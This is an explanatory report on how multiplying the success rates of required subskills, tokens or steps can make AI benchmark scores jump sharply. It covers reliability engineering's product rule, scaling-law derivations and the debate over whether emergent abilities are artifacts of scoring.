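# Multiplying subskill success rates as an explanation of sharp jumps in AI capability

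## What the product model claims

The product model is one explanation of why an AI system's success rate on a task can stay near zero while the system steadily improves, and then climb quickly. In this model, the task requires several abilities, and a failure in any one of them makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then roughly the product of the chances of getting each part right, which stays small until every one of those chances is fairly large.

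A beginner baking bread gets a proper loaf only if she measures the ingredients correctly, keeps the yeast alive, kneads the dough for long enough, judges when it has risen and times the oven. If she gets each part right half the time, she bakes a proper loaf about once in 32 attempts, and anyone who saw only the loaves would say that she couldn't bake. When practice raises her success rate on each part to 80%, her chance of a proper loaf is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% for each part, it is about 77%.

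Baking a loaf of bread is a *composite task*, one that succeeds only if all the abilities it requires succeed. Those abilities are its *subskills*. Each has a *success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Someone could in principle measure each rate separately, for example by giving a beginner dough that has already risen and asking her only to bake it. If a task has k independent subskills, all with the same success rate p, the product model gives the composite success rate as P = p^k.

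*Independence* means that failing at one subskill makes failure at another neither more nor less likely. If the 80% baker makes all her mistakes on the same bad days, she gets a loaf 80% of the time. If her mistakes never coincide, every attempt contains exactly one of them and she never gets a loaf. The five success rates alone therefore allow any overall rate from 0% to 80%, and assuming independence narrows this to 33%. At 95% per subskill the range is only 75% to 95%, so the assumption matters most while the subskills are still mediocre.

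### The curves that need explaining

AI researchers became interested in this arithmetic because language models' performance on particular tasks improved less regularly than researchers had come to expect by 2022. Their expectations came from scaling laws. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula, usually a power law, for how a model's error falls as its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data or training computation grow. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by the same percentage. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves for a model's error at predicting text span more than seven orders of magnitude.

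Arithmetic is their clearest example. BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of over 200 tests for language models, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score then jumped sharply at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the jump at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. No one could have predicted from the smaller models' scores where the jump would occur.

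Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In this report, *emergence* also covers abilities that appear with longer training. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 such abilities in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper. These models are now several generations old, and the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did not. The curves of performance against scale matter today because they prompted the search for an explanation.

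Wei and colleagues offered the product idea only in passing, as one of several possibilities. They noted, crediting the BIG-bench paper for the general point about scoring, that a test which accepts only an exact match to a long answer can make compounding small improvements look like a sudden ability. They thought something similar might happen with multi-step problems where only the final answer earns credit. Their own list provides weak support for this. GPT-3 managed three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits. Longer sums would arrive later if each one multiplied more success rates together, but also if they simply needed a network with more capacity.

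They judged the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for two reasons. The jump in final answers doesn't explain why the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance, if they do. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option and there is no long answer to get wrong. One alternative they mention would give a sharp curve without multiplying success rates. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers, and a network too shallow for the problem would fail however good it was at each step.

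### A rule from missile engineering

The multiplication is much older than language models. Reliability engineers call it the product rule for components in series, or Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 missile during the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, relate that the first ten V-1s all failed, despite high-quality parts and careful attention to detail. Lusser then joined as a consultant and derived the rule that the reliability of a system that needs all its components is the product of their reliabilities. He may share the credit with Eric Pieruschka, to whom the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the underlying theory. Pieruschka reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n.

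Engineers were surprised by how quickly a system's reliability falls as reliable parts are added. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with fifty components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with three hundred works 5% of the time. He also calculated that, to keep the whole missile's failure rate to 5%, a designer who divides it into five large components can allow each a failure rate of 1%, while a designer who divides the same missile into fifty smaller ones can allow each only 0.1%. A component's success rate therefore means little unless we know how finely the system has been divided, and the same is true of subskills.

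Carhart also described how a backup component can raise reliability. If a guidance system works 75% of the time and the designer adds a second one that takes over when the first fails, both fail only about 6% of the time (25% of 25%), so reliability rises to about 94%, assuming the switch between them works. Engineers therefore use the product rule for only one of several kinds of system. In the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the series model applies when component failures are independent and the first failure brings the system down. The handbook has separate models for systems with spare components and for systems that need only some minimum number of their components to work.

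Missile engineers had an easier job than AI researchers in one respect, because they had a parts list and could test a valve or a vacuum tube on a bench. They worried about how low the product falls as a machine gets more complex, whereas the question about AI is how the product changes when the complexity of the task stays fixed and the parts get better.

### Five premises

The explanation depends on five premises when applied to AI. Researchers can test each one separately, and any one could be false while the others are true.

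1. *The task divides into subskills.* There is some list of abilities that the task draws on, and someone can measure each of them apart from the rest. Neural networks don't come with such a list, so a researcher has to propose one, and a different researcher may propose a longer one.
2. *The task requires all of them.* Nothing plays the part of Carhart's second guidance system. If the baker can buy ready-made dough, her kneading stops mattering.
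3. *Their failures are independent.* Knowing that the system failed at one subskill on some attempt gives no information about the others.
4. *Each subskill improves smoothly* as the system grows or trains for longer.
5. *Combining them costs nothing extra.* A system that performs each subskill at a given rate in isolation performs it at the same rate in the middle of the whole task, with everything else going on.

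Unlike the other premises, the fourth isn't needed for the formula to hold. If the success rate on one subskill jumps from 10% to 90%, the product jumps too, and the multiplication is still correct. But the multiplication doesn't explain the jump, because it was already there in the subskill. The first difficulty that Wei and colleagues raised concerns this case. If intermediate steps improve as abruptly as final answers, the jumps in those steps still need an explanation.

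If the other premises fail, the composite success rate can be higher or lower than the product of the subskill rates. It is higher if there is another way to succeed at the task, or if failures tend to occur on the same attempts. It is lower if combining the subskills makes them harder to perform. Because these errors can offset each other, a composite rate close to the product is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, unless someone has also checked each premise separately.

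The fifth premise is hard to test because a defender of the model can always add another subskill. Suppose a system succeeds at each of five subskills 95% of the time, which gives a product of 77%, but succeeds at the whole task only 40% of the time. The defender can say that "putting it together" was a sixth subskill with a success rate of about 52%, and the formula fits again. This is legitimate if someone can measure the sixth subskill on other tasks and get a similar rate, but otherwise it only gives the discrepancy a name.

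### Skills, steps and tokens

The factors in the product model differ in important ways from one use to another. They may be different skills, repeated steps that use one skill, or the tokens of an answer that must match the reference exactly.

The bread example multiplies the success rates of different skills. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) give the fullest statement of this version in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a study of image generators. To draw a small blue triangle, a system has to get the size, the colour and the shape right, which they compare to a logical AND. They hypothesize that the sudden gains in large neural networks are partly due to such tasks, in which progress on each required concept multiplies the effect of progress on the others.

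Their toy calculation makes the assumptions explicit. There are n basic abilities, and in each step of training the system has probability p of acquiring any one that it still lacks. After t steps the chance that it has a particular ability is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has all of them is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If p is 10% and n is five, then after 5 steps the system has any given ability with probability 41%, but all five with probability only about 1%. After 10 steps the probabilities are 65% and 12%, and after 20 they are 88% and 52%. Okawa and colleagues state that this calculation assumes the abilities are independent and never forgotten. The calculation also bears on the fourth premise, because it treats each ability as either absent or fully present, and only the probability of having it rises smoothly. In a single training run, each ability would therefore appear all at once,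 and the composite task would become possible when the last one appeared.

A task can also repeat one skill many times. Someone adding a long column of figures uses much the same skill at every line, so k is the number of times the task uses that skill. There is only one learning curve, so no single weak ability holds the rest back, and a longer column raises k without requiring a new skill. Wei and colleagues had this case in mind when they wrote about multi-step problems that earn no partial credit, though they gave it a few sentences and no formula.

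With tokens, the multiplication comes from the marking scheme. A *token* is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text: a word, a piece of a word, sometimes a digit. If the marker gives credit only when the whole answer matches, every token has to be correct. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, wrote this down as part of an argument that many published jumps come from the choice of score. They start from a scaling law in which the model's loss on each token, a measure of how improbable it made the correct one, falls with the number of parameters N as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is exp(−loss), and for an answer of L tokens

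accuracy ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L.

For a five-token answer, a loss of 1 per token means that each token is right 37% of the time and the whole answer 0.7% of the time. At a loss of 0.3, those figures are 74% and 22%, and at 0.1 they are 90% and 61%. The loss itself follows a smooth scaling law throughout. In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption "is not true", but defend it by saying that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

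The choice of factor affects what a sharp curve can mean. If the factors are tokens, giving credit for each correct digit will show steady progress in the same answers. Partial credit is much less useful if the factors are steps in baking bread, because a baker who measures the flour well can still end up with no bread.

A single sum can contain all three kinds. To work out 347 + 285, a system needs two different skills, adding single digits and carrying. It applies them column by column, in three repeated steps. It then writes 632, which may be one token or three, depending on how the model divides up numbers. An analyst could set k at two or at three but would have to choose, because multiplying the success rates from all three descriptions would count the same mistakes more than once. A forgotten carry, for example, is also a failed step and a wrong digit in the answer.

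## How the number of subskills sets the onset and the steepness

An analyst who counts three subskills in 347 + 285 predicts a different curve from one who counts two. With more subskills, success always comes later. Whether it also rises more steeply depends on what the horizontal axis measures: the subskills' own success rates, the size of the network, or the time spent training it.

Two numbers describe the climb. The *onset* is the point on the axis where the composite success rate reaches 10%, which is about where a test of a few dozen questions begins to record any successes. The *rise width* is the distance along the axis from there to 90%, so a small width means a steep curve. The simplest case has k independent subskills with the same success rate.

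### Against the success rate of each subskill

A composite success rate of P requires a subskill success rate of p = P^(1/k), which follows from the product formula P = p^k.

| Subskills (k) | p at 10% composite success | p at 50% | p at 90% | Rise width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 80 points |
| 5 | 63% | 87% | 97.9% | 35 points |
| 10 | 79% | 93% | 99.0% | 20 points |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.2 points |

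On this axis, more subskills make the curve steeper. Its slope is kp^(k−1), which equals k at p = 1. Raising ten subskills from 99% to 100% adds almost ten points to the composite rate, and raising a hundred subskills by the same amount adds 63.

When k is large, the composite rate P depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures per attempt, m = k(1 − p). Ten subskills that each fail 10% of the time and a hundred that each fail 1% of the time both have m = 1, and their composite rates are 34.9% and 36.6%. As k grows with m fixed, P approaches e^(−m), which is 36.8% for m = 1. Onset then comes when m has fallen to 2.3, and 90% success when it has fallen to about 0.1. The rise width shrinks roughly as 2.2/k.

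This axis exaggerates the sharpness, though, because it squeezes the hardest improvements into a small space. To cover the 2.2 points between 97.7% and 99.9%, a system has to cut its failure rate on each subskill from 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of about 22. The task with a hundred subskills therefore requires a larger proportional cut in failures than a task with one subskill, which needs only a ninefold cut to go from 10% to 90%.

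A subskill's loss can be defined as it was for tokens, as −ln p, where p is the success rate. This is close to the failure rate when p is close to 1. Since the success rates multiply, the losses add, and the composite loss is k times the loss on one subskill. Composite success is 10%, the onset of the rise, at a composite loss of 2.30, and 90% at a loss of 0.105. Between these two points, each subskill's loss must fall by a factor of 21.9, or about four and a half halvings. This factor is the same for any k, but doubling k means that each subskill's loss must halve once more before the rise begins.

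The width of the rise on any other axis therefore depends on how long those four and a half halvings take.

### Against the size of the network

Researchers usually plot test scores against parameters or training computation on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Suppose that each subskill's loss follows a scaling law, −ln p = cN^(−a). Here N is the number of parameters, c is larger for harder subskills, and a is a positive exponent that sets how quickly the loss falls. Adding up k such losses gives

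P = exp(−kcN^(−a)).

Solving for the scale at which the composite rate reaches P gives

ln N = [ln k + ln c − ln(−ln P)] / a.

The number of subskills, k, affects the ln N needed to reach a success rate P only through the term ln k, which is the same whether P is 10%, 50% or 90%. Going from one subskill to k therefore shifts the whole curve to the right by (ln k)/a without changing its shape. The rise width is 3.08/a in units of ln N, or 1.34/a factors of ten in N, for one subskill or for a thousand.

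| Exponent a | Rise width | Delay when one subskill becomes ten | Steepest gain per tenfold growth in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 factors of ten (about 29,000 times) | about 2,150 times the scale | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 2.7 factors of ten (about 480 times) | 100 times the scale | 42 points |

The gain is steepest at a composite success rate of 37%, which is also the same for any k. On a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of added parameters, extra subskills make the rise slower. The parameter counts at which the rise starts and ends both grow by a factor of k^(1/a), so the gap between them does too.

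*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same curve for the tokens of an answer and allows each token its own difficulty. The sum of these difficulties then replaces kc in the formula, so a subskill ten times as hard as the others delays the rise as much as ten ordinary ones would. The derivation requires every token to have the same exponent, because unequal exponents change the shape of the curve. It also assumes that a capable enough model would get each token right with near certainty, and that one way of writing the correct answer is much more probable than any other.

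They tested the bottom of the curve, where an ordinary test records only zeros. They sampled answers to each question until one passed, up to about 100,000 attempts, and divided the passes by the attempts. If the formula holds, ln(−ln P) plotted against ln N is a straight line. For models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, the plot was close to straight on three tests: writing short programs, naming films from emoji and working out dates. In one series of models, a line fitted to those with up to 1.5 billion parameters predicted that the largest would solve 6.6% of the programming problems, and it solved 6.0%. On other tests the points curved away from a straight line. Even the largest model averaged below 10% on each of the three tests where the line fit well, so these results test the formula only in the approach to onset, not the width of the rise.

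Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, cover more of the rise in scores. At Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted the formula to twelve standard tests, with training computation in place of N. They chose the formula partly because some scores curve upwards at small budgets and level off at large ones, a pattern that a plain power law for accuracy can't fit. From runs with up to 6 × 10^21 training operations, they predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as many. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a test of school mathematics problems.

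For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected the scores for guessing. With four options, chance is 25%, so a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25)/75, or 20%, and the 10% onset corresponds to a raw score of 32.5%. They also excluded runs less than five points above chance from the extrapolation fits, which removes most of the flat stretch that the product model is supposed to explain. This study therefore covers the climb, while the other covers the flat stretch.

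Neither fit is evidence that success rates multiply. In the formula, k and c appear only as a product, so a task with ten subskills has the same curve as a task with one subskill that is ten times as hard. A good fit therefore supports the power law for the loss, but not any particular number of subskills. Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why the formula works.

### How long the rise takes at realistic exponents

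Fits of a language model's overall error at predicting text against training computation give a rough estimate of the exponent a. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), which compares models that read text byte by byte with models that read tokens, reports twelve such fits, with exponents from 0.33 to 0.55. If subskills improved at those rates, the rise from 10% to 90% would take 2.4 to 4.1 orders of magnitude more computation.

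*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports slower improvement. When developers split computation optimally between a larger network and more training text, an exponent of 1/6 fits the data closely, and the rise would span eight orders of magnitude in computation. The best network size in those fits grows as computation to the power 0.52, so the exponent for parameters is about 0.32 and the same rise spans 4.2 orders of magnitude. A width given in orders of magnitude therefore means little unless we know which quantity is growing.

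The eight factors of ten are an extrapolation, since the data behind that fit span little more than three factors of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that such a law holds locally and that its slope can change between regimes. These exponents also describe error averaged over every kind of text, and the subskills of one task may improve faster or slower than that average.

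An example from Hu and colleagues suggests that they can improve much faster. On one of the easier programming problems, the success rate rose from 0.4% at 30 million parameters to 80% at 1.5 billion. The loss fell about 25-fold while the network grew 50-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.8 and a rise from 10% to 90% over a 43-fold increase in parameters. Hu and colleagues gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so computation grew as the square of the parameters, and the same rise took about 1,900 times the computation. This estimate is rough because it uses only the two end points for one question, and that question's success rate hardly changed between 200 and 500 million parameters. The average score on a test with many questions will usually rise more slowly than the success rate on a single question, because the questions reach their onsets at different scales.

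To fit the whole rise into a tenfold increase in scale, a would have to be about 1.3, far higher than any of the exponents above. Multiplying subskills with exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 keeps a task's success rate too low to notice for a long time. The rate then rises fairly quickly from 0.1% to 10%, over a ninefold increase in scale at a = 0.5 and a 39-fold increase at a = 0.3, but the predicted climb after that is slow. If a score jumps from near zero to near perfect between neighbouring model sizes, the subskills must be improving much faster than overall error does, or something besides multiplication is contributing to the jump.

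The calculation also assumes that each subskill's loss can fall to zero. Scaling laws for text include a floor, an amount of error that remains at any scale, because nobody can predict every next word. If subskills have floors too, the composite success rate has a ceiling that drops as the number of subskills grows. When each subskill always fails at least 1% of the time, a task that needs ten subskills can reach at most 90%, and one that needs a hundred can reach at most 37%. Krajewski and colleagues leave the floor out of their main formula, reasoning that a perfect score is possible in principle, and offer a version with a lower ceiling for tests that contain mislabelled questions.

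### Subskills that follow an S-curve

The fixed width might be a peculiarity of power laws. Each subskill could instead follow a logistic curve, the symmetrical S-shape that statisticians often use for probabilities. Some data support this. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is a logistic function of the gap between the two, and a second number for each question sets how steeply the probability changes with that gap. They applied the method to 6,612 saved versions of language models and 37,682 questions, and found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

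Suppose each subskill has a success rate of p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x increases steadily with the logarithm of scale. The success rate on a single subskill rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 4.39 in x. For a task that needs k subskills, the success rate is p^k, and the same rise takes 3.31 for five subskills, 3.20 for ten and 3.10 for a hundred. It never takes less than 3.08. Adding subskills therefore makes the rise steeper, but shortens it by at most 30%, and going from one subskill to five accounts for over four-fifths of that reduction.

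The limit is again 3.08 because the top of a logistic curve behaves like a power law. Once x is well above zero, the failure rate is close to e^(−x), so it shrinks by the same factor with each equal step in x. A task with many subskills doesn't reach onset until every subskill is in this upper region, so the bottom half of the logistic curve doesn't affect the rise.

Multiplication also makes the composite curve lopsided. A single logistic subskill covers the same horizontal distance rising from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, but with ten subskills the rise from 10% to 50% takes up only about 40% of the distance between 10% and 90%. An analyst could in principle use this asymmetry to detect multiplication, but it is small and would be hard to see in noisy scores. Truong and colleagues fitted their curves to whole test questions, many of which presumably need several abilities, so their results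 don't establish that individual subskills follow a logistic curve.

### Against training time

The third axis is the number of training steps within one run. Written with r for the fixed chance of learning a missing ability at each step and k for the number of abilities, the toy formula from Okawa and colleagues is

P = (1 − (1 − r)^t)^k.

To find the time at which P reaches a chosen level, take the k-th root of both sides, rearrange to get (1 − r)^t = 1 − P^(1/k), and take logarithms:

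t = ln(1 − P^(1/k)) / ln(1 − r).

Okawa and colleagues call this the critical time and round it up to a whole step. The times below assume a 1% chance of learning each ability at each step and are rounded to the nearest step.

| Abilities (k) | 10% | 50% | 90% | Rise width | Time to 90% ÷ time to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 219 steps | 22 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 296 steps | 2.9 |
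| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 306 steps | 1.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of abilities adds only about 230 steps to the delay, which is why Okawa and colleagues describe progress on increasingly complex combinations as logarithmic. When k is large, the median time is close to (ln k + 0.37)/r.

They also write that more composition brings "much sharper learning dynamics", which the table supports only in part. As the number of abilities grows, the rise from 10% to 90% lengthens from 219 steps to 306, and levels off at 307. The steepest part of the curve also gets gentler. P gains a full percentage point in the first step with one ability, but never more than 0.37 points in a step with a hundred. The rise is sharper only relative to the time before it. P takes 22 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10% with one ability, but only 1.8 times as long with a hundred, because it stays below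 10% for the first 376 steps.

In this model, each ability arrives all at once, so P is the share of training runs in which the whole combination has arrived. The width of the rise therefore measures how much the combination's arrival time varies between runs.

The falling ratio depends on the chance of learning staying fixed. With r at 1%, the probability that an ability is still missing halves about every 69 steps throughout training, so four and a half halvings always take about 307 steps. Scaling laws, which *From Approximation to Emergence* defines for training data as well as for network size and computation, behave differently, because under a power law each halving takes longer than the last. If a subskill's loss fell as a power of the number of steps, the time to 90% would be the same multiple of the time to 10% for one subskill as for a hundred. The abilities also weren't equal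 in the image generator experiments behind the toy calculation, and one that arrived late held back the rest.

### When more subskills make the rise sharper

The answers differ because subskills can approach perfection in different ways, and a task with many subskills doesn't reach onset until each of them is nearly perfect. If subskills reach 100% at a definite point on the axis, as they do when the axis is p itself, the rise narrows in proportion to 1/k. If their failure rates halve at regular intervals, the rise starts later but keeps nearly the same length. If each halving takes longer than the last, as it does under a power law on an ordinary axis, the rise gets longer. On a logarithmic axis, the power law's halvings are evenly spaced, so the curve keeps its shape.

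Adding subskills makes the rise sharper when composite success is plotted against subskill success. The same is true for training time if "sharper" means that the rise is short compared with the wait before it, and if learning has the steady halving of the toy model. The claim does not hold in general when performance is plotted against the logarithm of model size. In that case, adding logistic subskills sharpens the rise modestly, with almost all of the effect coming from the first few, and adding power-law subskills has no effect on sharpness.

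Jumps look sharp partly because of how people draw charts. A chart of the toy model that runs from zero to just past the end of the rise covers about 700 steps for a hundred abilities and about 230 for one. The rise for a hundred abilities lasts longer, but it takes up less than half the width of its chart, while the rise for one takes up nearly the full width.

For power-law subskills, then, a steep curve against log scale indicates a large exponent a, whatever the number of subskills k. Increasing k delays the rise, which a researcher can test by varying k while keeping the skill the same, for example with longer addition problems. If each digit counts as one use of the same skill, going from three digits to five should multiply the scale at onset by (5/3)^(1/a), which is 2.8 at a = 0.5 and 5.5 at a = 0.3. The two curves should run parallel on a logarithmic axis.

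## Whether the jump is in the system or in the score

Arithmetic problems of different lengths are also the main evidence for the view that many sudden jumps come from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that GPT-3's exact-match scores in arithmetic had shot up. They argued that exact-match scoring, which gives an answer of L tokens a score of about p^L if each token is right with probability p, had hidden a smooth fall in per-token error. They thought the jump could also look more abrupt if a test had too few questions to register rare successes, or if there were too few large models to fill in the steep part of the curve.

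### Marking GPT-3's sums again

If the jump comes from the scoring, it should disappear when the same answers get partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues used the token edit distance, which counts the tokens to change, add or remove to reach the correct answer. For a five-token answer, this is about 5(1 − p), where p is the chance of getting each token right. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, while the exact-match score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

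"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped as the models got larger, while the edit distance for the same answers improved steadily. With more test questions, all four models scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, which means that each extra token multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. This is the most direct support for multiplying success rates, since many other explanations also allow steady improvement under partial credit.

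Under the formula they use as an illustration, though, partial credit should rise just as steeply as the exact-match score, only at a smaller model size. The share of correct tokens follows the curve for a one-token answer, which under a power law has the same shape on a logarithmic axis as the curve for a longer answer. For five tokens and an exponent of 0.5, partial credit should rise at one twenty-fifth of the parameter count. The models they tested span a factor of 500 in size, so the results could easily have included the middle of the partial-credit curve but only the bottom of the exact-match curve. A guessed digit is also right about one time in ten, so partial credit never starts from zero. On this reading, exact-match scoring delays the rise more than it sharpens it.

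### Two scores behind most of the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-bench. Only four of the suite's 39 preferred scores appear in a hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, account for over 92% of the entries. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

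"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the jumps on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, multiple choice grade and exact string match. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks were scored with those metrics. If most were, most of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. The paper also includes a more informative comparison, which keeps the tasks and the model fixed and changes only the score. It rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability that the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

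Schaeffer and colleagues could also produce jumps deliberately. A small network that reads handwritten digits gets gradually more accurate as it grows. If it gets credit only for reading every digit in a batch correctly, an "ability" appears suddenly at some size. The images are independent, so multiplying the success rates is exact here, and nobody would say that the network had learned anything new at that size. They concluded that the choice of score probably explains the published jumps, though they added that language models may still have emergent abilities.

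### When partial success has no use

Okawa and colleagues used the same algebra but drew the opposite conclusion, that the jump was real. They scored their image generator both by multiplying its success rates for shape, colour and size and by adding them, and wrote that the additive score was "deceptively suggesting smooth progress".

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of someone learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. She jumps steadily higher as she trains, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises quickly. For example, if her jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, her success rate goes from 10% to 90% as the average rises from about 94 to 106 centimetres.

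The hurdler's legs don't change abruptly, so Schaeffer and colleagues would be right to deny that she suddenly acquires a talent. But when she can jump only 80 centimetres, she can't clear the hurdle, however she is scored. Likewise, an accountant who needs a correct total can't use one with a single wrong digit. Where partial success has no use, the all-or-nothing score is the correct measure of what people can do with the system. Partial credit measures how far the system is from being useful, which is what a forecaster wants to know. The sudden change in what the system can do is therefore real, and "mirage" is a poor word for it, even if the word is fair for a sudden change in learning that didn't take place.

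The hurdle example involves one quantity passing a fixed level, with no multiplication. Barak brings in multiplication for reasoning tasks, where a model has to get a series of steps right and one error can send it off course. His main objection to the mirage view is about prediction. A coach can measure jump height and knows how high the hurdle is, but we may not know how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them. We could then predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will manage with ten times the computation. I find this the stronger consideration because the regraded sums were an easy case, in which the parts of a number are obviously its digits.

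He also mentions a case in which partial credit wouldn't have helped. A network learns parity (whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even) without being told which bits matter. Its error and its loss both drop abruptly, even though loss is a continuous measure. Only the network's weights on the relevant bits show more gradual progress. So something inside a system can improve steadily without affecting any score of the system's answers.

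### Why multiple choice needs another account

Schaeffer and colleagues note that reported jumps are most common under the multiple-choice grade. The p^L argument doesn't easily explain these jumps, because a model usually answers a multiple-choice question with one letter. L is then 1, and there are no further token success rates to multiply.

The grade can change abruptly because the correct option has to be more probable than each of the others. This works like Barak's hurdle, except that the height of the hurdle is the probability of the most probable wrong option, which shifts as the model changes. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option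 gets 20% and the answer is right. If it puts the other 60% on a single wrong option, the answer is wrong.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" tracked individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve tests. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the probabilities were rescaled to count only the available options, this fell to about 40% of the questions. Grading the answers as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score didn't restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. So the Brier score can smooth out jumps, as it did for LaMDA, without making performance easier to predict from training computation.

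Multiplication could still matter for multiple-choice questions, but the factors would have to be success rates on skills. If a question requires two facts and some arithmetic, a model can go wrong in three ways even if the answer is a single letter. Guessing keeps the score from falling to zero, so a researcher would have to correct for it before checking whether the score matches the product of the skills' success rates.

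### Runs that split into two groups

Because training is expensive, researchers usually train one model at each size and draw a curve through the results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, an ICML 2026 paper. They varied only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

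In one experiment, networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 training runs at each network size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded at the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Training a single network at each size might therefore have shown a sharp jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seed.

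Only one change was truly sudden. No network could handle the longer sums until it had three layers (or two attention heads per layer, when Zhao and colleagues varied the width instead). At that size, a group of runs succeeded, though most still failed. A capability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a single run is likely to show it.

Exact-match marking could by itself split networks into two groups. On a 40-digit answer, a network that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores about 1%, while one that does so 99.9% of the time scores 96%. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found two groups. This doesn't fully answer the mirage argument, because a score based on the worst token gives no credit for the other 39.

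Their experiment with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, avoids that problem because each answer is one letter. They took pretrained language models from the Qwen2.5 family, randomized the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or above. The loss on the answers also split across runs, while the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak. With the same mixture, all the runs of a model three times the size scored around 25% or better.

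Guessing scores 25%, so the groups differed mostly in whether a run had learned to reply with a valid letter. A correct answer requires that and some knowledge of the subject, so this looks like a composite task with two subskills. But each run had either learned to reply with a valid letter or not, so the jump was already in that subskill.

The toy formula from Okawa and colleagues predicts two groups of runs, because it treats each ability as either present or absent in a run. Finding two groups is evidence against the version of the product model in which every subskill improves smoothly within each run.

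In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined individual training runs of Pythia, a series of small language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten runs per size, each with a different random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, where the answer is a single token. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it, though at different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

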